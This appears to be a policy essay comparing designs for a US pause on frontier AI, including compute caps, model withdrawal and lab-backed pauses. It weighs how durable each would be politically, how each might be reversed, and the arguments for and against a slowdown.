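### Three ways to design a pause

A cap could leave existing models in use. *Pause For Thought* reports that participants in a 2023 debate largely agreed that a successful pause would ban only the most advanced new models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses would remain legal.

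*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a newer version might work. Each AI company would log its chip use, and an independent auditor would check the records. The company would then move chips from research that makes models more capable to other work, such as safety research and serving customers. In the paper's illustration, the share used for capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would have about 2.7 times as much computing power, which could lower prices and loosen usage limits.

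Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. This cap would only slow development, so a full pause would need a stricter one. A cap would probably anger chipmakers less than a ban on construction would. They might even like a cap set at a fixed percentage, because a company could double its research by doubling its chips, but that extra research would weaken the slowdown.

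The most likely route to reversal here is gradual erosion. Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to define. A company could relabel its experiments, or persuade Congress to raise the cap from 15 to 18 percent and later to 22. Belrose similarly expected labs to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Customers would get better service because of the cap, but they might not know the cap was the reason. Auditors and companies that sell applications would have a clearer reason to defend it.

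Withdrawing existing models would go further than a frontier pause requires, and it would provoke the broadest response. Businesses would lose tools they use every day, and hundreds of millions of people would lose a familiar product. The reaction was muted when two Anthropic models became unavailable in June 2026, but a general withdrawal would last longer and leave people without good substitutes.

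Such a withdrawal would also cut off much of the labs' income, so their large business customers might have to lead the opposition. These customers could go to court, lobby for repeal or ask a friendly president not to enforce the law. Many people would keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded, as drinkers kept finding alcohol during Prohibition. The most visible winners would be workers who had lost jobs or pay to AI. Some belong to unions, which could defend the ban, but many of these workers would need the same AI tools in their next jobs.

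If the leading labs accepted a pause, it would have rich defenders from the start, because it would stop rivals from overtaking them and spare them the cost of racing. The labs could also report violations, since they know the technology better than any regulator. They have already begun to agree on inspections. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman called Amodei's plan for outside evaluators "a great idea" and promised to do the same.

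The labs' support would also create opponents. Startups, open-weight developers, accelerationists and people on the left who worry about monopoly could all attack the pause as a cartel. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has already told the labs to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended", according to the Washington Free Beacon. Competition lawsuits would be an obvious way to reverse the pause. It could also be reversed if one lab decided that it could win the race and withdrew its support.

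| Design | Who would organize most | Easiest routes to reversal | Who would defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap that leaves existing models in use | Labs, accelerationists and people focused on China | Higher caps, looser definitions, weak audits | Auditors, application companies and perhaps customers |
| Withdrawal of existing models | Businesses, users, labs and investors | Repeal, litigation, nonenforcement | Unions and displaced workers |
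| A pause the leading labs accept | Startups, open-weight developers, accelerationists and critics of monopoly | Competition lawsuits, or a lab changing its mind | The leading labs |

The cap looks easiest to defend, because it takes nothing away from users and could benefit them. A pause with the labs' support might survive even better, but the labs will probably accept only a limit too mild to count as a pause. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, for example, would only slow development.

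### Too short or too long?

Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. She expected safety research to suffer because researchers need advanced models to test their ideas. She wrote that before GPT-3 in 2020, they had little to study and their theories mostly failed. She also expected development to move to countries with looser rules. She predicted that chips would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it would cause a dangerous jump in capability.

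She thought the politics would make that jump worse. The decision to lift the pause would become a culture war issue with little connection to safety research, and progress abroad would pressure governments to end the pause quickly. A careful, gradual end would then be unlikely.

Some of Belrose's premises are out of date. She assumed that a pause would leave researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4. Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about serious misbehavior, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. Belrose's objection would still apply to a long pause, once researchers had learned what they could from the models they had.

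Belrose also expected AI to improve gradually if governments left it alone. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development. A sudden jump is therefore possible even without a pause, which weakens the argument that a pause would create that danger. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, by a supporter of a pause, argues that removing humans from AI research would speed up progress much more than any jump from stockpiled computing power.

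Belrose complained, correctly, that most proposals for a pause in 2023 ignored hardware. But the data center moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would restrict hardware directly and ban exports of advanced chips to countries without similar laws. Belrose's political predictions have held up better, since the parties' leaders already disagree about slowing AI and rivalry with China dominates the case against it.

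Matthew Barnett, whose essay Belrose recommends, worried that a pause might never end. In 2023 he gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed end date. Nobody can strictly prove that an AI system is safe, so he expected governments to keep extending a temporary pause. He cited Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power. That example is weaker than it looks, because Germany had a strong antinuclear movement and had planned a phaseout before the accident.

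Barnett and Belrose both expected a jump in capability when a pause ended, but Belrose thought foreign progress would force governments to end it quickly, while Barnett thought fear of the jump would make them wait. The terms of the law can influence which happens, because they determine who has to act. Supporters must win another vote if the pause expires after two years, but if it continues until an agency approves new rules, opponents must get that approval.

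The Sanders and Casar bill sets no end date for its pause, which would last until a new department issued safety rules. A cautious department could take years to write them, but a president who disliked the pause could appoint officials to write weak rules within months, so the pause might still be short.

Both writers also expected enforcement to become harder as computing got cheaper. Barnett therefore feared that a permanent pause would require a worldwide police state. Governments might instead keep the law and enforce it badly, as New York did under Prohibition. That seems more likely in the United States, where a ban can survive for years after officials lose interest in it.

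Supporters of a pause have several answers to these worries. In an exchange below Belrose's essay, a critic called a pause a stopgap that would allow time for stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that calling it a stopgap doesn't guarantee that the regulation will follow. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then seeking an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This plan at least has a condition for ending the pause, but politicians would disagree about whether China had refused.

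Leicht doubts that supporters would get the pause they want. A bill would need votes from people worried about jobs, electricity, wealth and the power of technology companies, many of whom care little about a treaty. He expects them to pass a domestic ban before an election and leave the treaty for later. Investment and talent would then move to other countries. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that American security officials would oppose a one-sided pause, and that the president would veto the bill or negotiate with other countries first. Leicht answers that this would require a movement strong enough to get the bill through Congress but too weak to stop officials from delaying it.

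Leicht is probably right about the coalition. It could unite to block a law, as it did when the Senate refused to override state AI rules, and still disagree about when a pause should end. But once a pause is law, its supporters again have the easier task of blocking a change. A broad coalition might therefore be better at defending a pause, even a badly designed one, than at agreeing on a good design.

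### Why an accelerationist might accept a slowdown

Some people who want rapid progress now favor pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, reduces the idea to the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht argues on political grounds that the worst outcome for a technological optimist is a crackdown that puts the government in control of AI after a frightening incident, and that a modest speed limit might prevent it.

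Suppose a crackdown would delay AI by five years and has a 30 percent chance of happening without a speed limit, for an expected delay of 1.5 years. If a speed limit would itself delay AI by one year but cut the chance of a crackdown to 5 percent, the expected delay falls to 1.25 years, so an accelerationist should accept the limit. If the chance of a crackdown without a limit were only 20 percent, the expected delay would be one year, and an accelerationist should reject the limit. Much of the disagreement among accelerationists may therefore be about how likely a crackdown is.

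Fist and Khan, who work at the pro-innovation Institute for Progress, make a related case that the government should prepare to limit only the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and move the resources to useful products and safety work. They warn that politicians under pressure might otherwise choose something much cruder. This argument could divide the opposition to a cap, but it would do little to reduce opposition to an open-ended pause, which Fist, Khan and Leicht would probably regard as the crackdown they want to avoid.

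### What to watch for

The signs below would help distinguish the possible outcomes after a pause became law.

| Outcome | Signs |
|---|---|
| A strong drive for repeal | Chipmakers and patient groups join the campaign, new donors keep giving after the first election, and a major party promises repeal in its platform |
| Quiet erosion | Congress raises the cap or adds exemptions, the agency loses inspectors, and companies relabel research while the law stays in force |
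| Support from the labs | Labs defend the pause in court and report violations, and audits show that they are using less computing power for capability research |
| An indefinite pause | The agency keeps extending the pause without publishing a test for ending it, and opponents start asking for exemptions instead of repeal |
| Demobilized winners | Safety groups lose donors and staff, and few supporters respond when Congress proposes a small change |

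Audited records of how the labs use their chips would be much better evidence than their public statements. Researchers should also compare political donations with those at the same point in the previous election cycle.
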